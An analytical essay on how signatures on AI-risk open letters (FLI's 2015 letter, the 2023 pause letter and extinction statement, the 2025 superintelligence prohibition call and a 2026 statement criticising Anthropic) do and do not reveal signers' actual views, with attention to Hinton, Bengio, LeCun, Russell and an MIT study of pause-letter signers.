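What people were quoted as saying on Slate Star Codex's 2015 list was a better guide to whether they would sign the 2023 extinction statement than their being on the list. Russell, Legg and David McAllester, the three living people on the list whose words supported the danger claim, all signed. Of the other seven, only Steve Omohundro is among the names that CAIS displays. Some of the remaining six may appear further down the list of signatories, and three correct predictions are not many.

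### Hinton and Bengio

Hinton and Bengio, two of the most eminent signatories of FLI's 2015 letter, are now two of the most eminent people warning about AI. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with LeCun. According to Alexander, Hinton left Google in 2023 to raise awareness of the danger, and put the chance that his invention would destroy humanity at between 10 and 50 per cent. Bengio began campaigning the same year and spoke of regretting his life's work. Their names are the first two on the extinction statement.

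If both men changed their minds in 2023, they were much less worried when they signed the letter in 2015. Their later alarm therefore makes their signatures weaker evidence that they were alarmed at the time. How much a signature shows depends on how often unworried people sign too, and in this case some of the most senior people in the field did.

The case is stronger for Bengio because he stated his views at the time. In 2015 he complained of fear-mongering and suspected that an intelligence explosion would stall. Such statements are better evidence than later recollections. People tend to tidy up the story of how they changed their minds, and a convert has a reason to exaggerate his earlier doubts, since sceptics are more easily persuaded by someone who once agreed with them. Hinton's views in 2015 are harder to determine from his signature and later career alone. He may already have thought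 the danger real but too distant to worry about.

Much of Bengio's change seems to concern timing. In the press release about the 2025 call, Hardin quotes him as saying that the most advanced AI systems could surpass most individuals at most cognitive tasks "within just a few years". Bengio wants scientists to work out how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", whether through wrong goals or human misuse, and he wants the public to have a stronger say. He still expects great benefits and speaks of advancing safely toward superintelligence rather than abandoning it.

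He has since changed his mind, but he could sign the 2015 letter again today without contradicting himself, so his signature is poor evidence of what he believed in 2015.

Alexander offers Hinton and Bengio as proof that experts outside the big companies are as concerned as those inside, and writes that neither was affiliated with a major AI company. This was true of Hinton only after he resigned from Google. FLI's list of 2015 signers gives his employers as the University of Toronto and Google. Still, his resignation suggests that he meant what he said, because he gave up a job to say it.

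### LeCun and Russell

LeCun signed the same letter as Hinton and Bengio and remained a sceptic. His name is not among those CAIS displays under the extinction statement. In October 2026 Alexander mentioned him only in a single parenthesis, noting that he runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried.

The parenthesis hints that the company explains LeCun's lack of worry. But he was already unworried in 2015, when he thought an AI uprising was very unlikely and very distant. In the same post, Alexander defends Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, against the charge that his warnings are a sales pitch. He points out that Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before he worked in the industry. The same reasoning supports LeCun, but less strongly, because in 2015 he ran Facebook's AI laboratory and so had a stake in the question then too.

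Etzioni was still a sceptic in 2016, when he had his public exchange with Dafoe and Russell.

Russell's position in 2025 was close to his position in 2014 and 2015. In a comment that Hardin quotes, he said he was asking only for proper precautions, because the developers themselves see "a significant chance" that the technology will wipe out humanity. He gave no figure of his own in either 2015 or 2025. Frank Wilczek, who wrote the 2014 Independent article with Russell, Hawking and Tegmark, also signed the 2025 call. A reader of that article could have predicted both men's later positions. Russell's signature on FLI's letter would not have helped, because it did not distinguish his views from those of LeCun, who also signed.

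Because some of these researchers later changed their views, the evidence from 2015 is easy to misread. A journalist can truthfully write that Hinton, Bengio and Russell all signed an open letter about AI in January 2015, and leave readers thinking that all three have been warning about AI risk ever since. That is true of Russell but not of Bengio. A doubter can make the opposite mistake by quoting Bengio's 2015 remarks as his current opinion.

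A change of mind in 2023 also does not show that a researcher had been hiding fears or had reasoned badly before. The AI systems of 2015 could recognise photographs and clumsily translate sentences. A researcher could reasonably judge the danger small on that evidence, and judge it differently eight years later because the systems had changed.

### Why people signed the pause letter

In March 2023, two months before the extinction statement, FLI published a letter calling on AI laboratories to take a six-month pause from training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 50,000 people signed within two months. A reader would naturally assume that the signers wanted such a pause and feared disaster without one.

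Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec questioned some of the signers for *Why They're Worried* (2023), a study they did for a course as students at MIT. They emailed the first hundred signers whose addresses were public and nearly every early signer connected with MIT, sending 143 emails in all. Thirty-seven people (26 per cent) contributed, and the students spoke with 21. The contributors included retired professors, active researchers, academic lawyers and company heads.

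Hardly any of these signers had much hope of a pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter described. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University who had also been a prominent signer in 2015, said he "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought that FLI was making the wrong request for the wrong reasons. One anonymous signer had not read the whole letter.

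They had signed for other purposes. Some wanted to slow the race between companies in a general way, or to give cautious managers an excuse to hold back. Others wanted to wake up regulators, or simply to get the public's attention. Their worries were mostly about the near future:

- false information and political manipulation
- people who become too attached to chatbots
- fraud and weapons
- lost jobs
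- the power of a few very large companies

James Koppel, who trains software engineers, was one of the few who worried mainly about extinction. He argued that even a 1 per cent chance of extinction would be reason enough not to build more powerful systems.

Struckman and Kupiec do not say how many of the 37 accepted the letter's literal demand. They write that "many" interviewees identified with the call for a pause, and that "more than a few" thought six months unrealistic or the wrong step. In their questionnaire, they rightly asked people to rate separately whether a moratorium was necessary and whether it would happen, since a person can want a pause without expecting one, but they give no totals in their discussion of the findings. Every contributor did accept that unrestrained speed was wrong for AI at that moment.

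The sample is small and far from random, and people with mixed feelings about the letter may have been keener to explain themselves than people who agreed with all of it. The study therefore can't show what share of the 50,000 signers had reservations, but serious reservations were common among the early, expert signers who replied, the people whose names had given the letter its authority.

At least six of the contributors also signed the extinction statement, among them Vardi and Andrew Barto, a founder of modern reinforcement learning. In late April, Vardi had told the students that "doomsday is not upon us", though he would not say whether it was coming. Barto had talked about propaganda and engineers who release products without testing them properly. People can therefore sign a statement about extinction even if they mostly worry about something else.

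Readers who assumed that the pause letter's signers believed everything in it were wrong. Readers of the 2015 letter could also go wrong in a second way, because many attributed to its signers a belief that the text did not state. The 2015 letter contained so little to object to that its signers probably agreed with it more fully than Vardi agreed with the pause letter. But if experts will sign a letter they dispute line by line because they like its general direction, they will certainly sign a mild one without weighing the single sentence that might concern control. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, told the students that "you don't agree with everything when you sign a document like this".

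### The call to prohibit superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which asks for much more than a pause. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support. One count of 71,390 signatures included 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. FLI's website now wrongly dates the press release to March 2026, and it has also misdated the 2015 letter.

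Signing the 2025 call means supporting a prohibition, which rules out many beliefs that were compatible with signing the 2015 letter. Selman and Toby Walsh signed the 2015 letter while telling reporters that superintelligence was not their main worry. Someone who only favours research on reliable AI has no reason to sign the 2025 call.

People may have signed the call for any of the reasons FLI mentions in its introduction, which include economic obsolescence, lost freedoms, national security and extinction. Hardin's list of signers includes Hinton, Bengio and Russell, the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. The actor Stephen Fry called superintelligence "a frontier too far", whereas Bengio wanted to know how to reach it safely. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called creating it immoral as well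 as dangerous. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about companies that use AI to "groom our kids" and make money from advertisements.

Russell and Max Tegmark, FLI's president, did not agree on what they had asked for. In the same press release, Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", while Tegmark said that experts "want to ban it". Tegmark also said that 95 per cent of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have subtracted from 100 the 5 per cent who, in FLI's poll, supported the current state of unregulated development. When the poll asked about superintelligence itself, 64 per cent said that nobody should develop it until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

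A missing signature is also harder to interpret when a statement makes a definite demand. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the extinction statement in 2023. By November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025), 15 current employees of the three companies had signed the new call, but none of their leaders had. Those leaders presumably include Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and its chief scientist for artificial general intelligence. The head of one Chinese company, Z.ai, did sign.

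It is easier for an executive to call preventing extinction a global priority, which lets him go on working as before, than to ask governments to prohibit what his own company is trying to build. Legg's apparent absence is therefore weak evidence of whether he still thinks the danger is serious. He may think it is serious but also believe that a prohibition would fail, or that his company would build the technology more safely than its rivals.

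### The statement about Anthropic

CAIS organised the most specific of these texts, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which appeared on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading. Its signers accuse the company of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI "could concentrate power and escape human control". They also accuse it of weakening its safety pledges, lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests, and using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. They conclude that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company".

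Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the signers included safety researchers, AI ethicists, supporters of open-source software and accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. Tegmark signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded an accelerationist movement under the name Beff Jezos. Steven Pinker, who had taken the sceptics' side in Edge's discussion of Bostrom's book, also signed. Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, said the signers "disagree on almost everything".

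People who disagree about Anthropic's warning can all sign the statement because it reports the warning without endorsing it. Those who believe the warning can condemn the company for ignoring it, while those who think it is nonsense can condemn the company for frightening people to gain influence. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) describes the target as a "disconnect" between the company's safety branding and its conduct, which people can object to without fearing superintelligence. Hendrycks similarly described the common ground as alarm at a company that has persuaded itself that its dominance serves "the greater good".

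The leaders of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had reasons that many of the others may not share. In FLI's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Tegmark accused Anthropic of endangering everyone for profit. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's chief executive, said that people would lose control of AI systems that build their own successors, and called for binding legislation to stop Anthropic's competitors as well. An accelerationist who signed because he dislikes "self-serving regulation" might not want such a law.

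FLI opened its announcement by saying that experts agree the pursuit of self-improving AI "will rapidly create systems we cannot control", and presented the statement as a response to this. The signers had not asserted that. FLI also quoted a sentence about curbing Anthropic's political influence that is not in the published text and may come from an earlier draft. In 2015 it was mostly journalists who exaggerated what signers had endorsed, but this time it was FLI, one of the organisations whose leaders had signed.

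The statement's 92 early signers include none of the ten people in the table, but they do include five of the 86 prominent signers of 2015, among them Tom Dietterich and Nate Soares, now president of MIRI. Soares has spent his career on the danger that AI will escape human control, a danger Dietterich judged small in 2015. Dietterich's signature in 2026 shows what he thinks of Anthropic's conduct, but not whether his view of AI has moved closer to Soares's.
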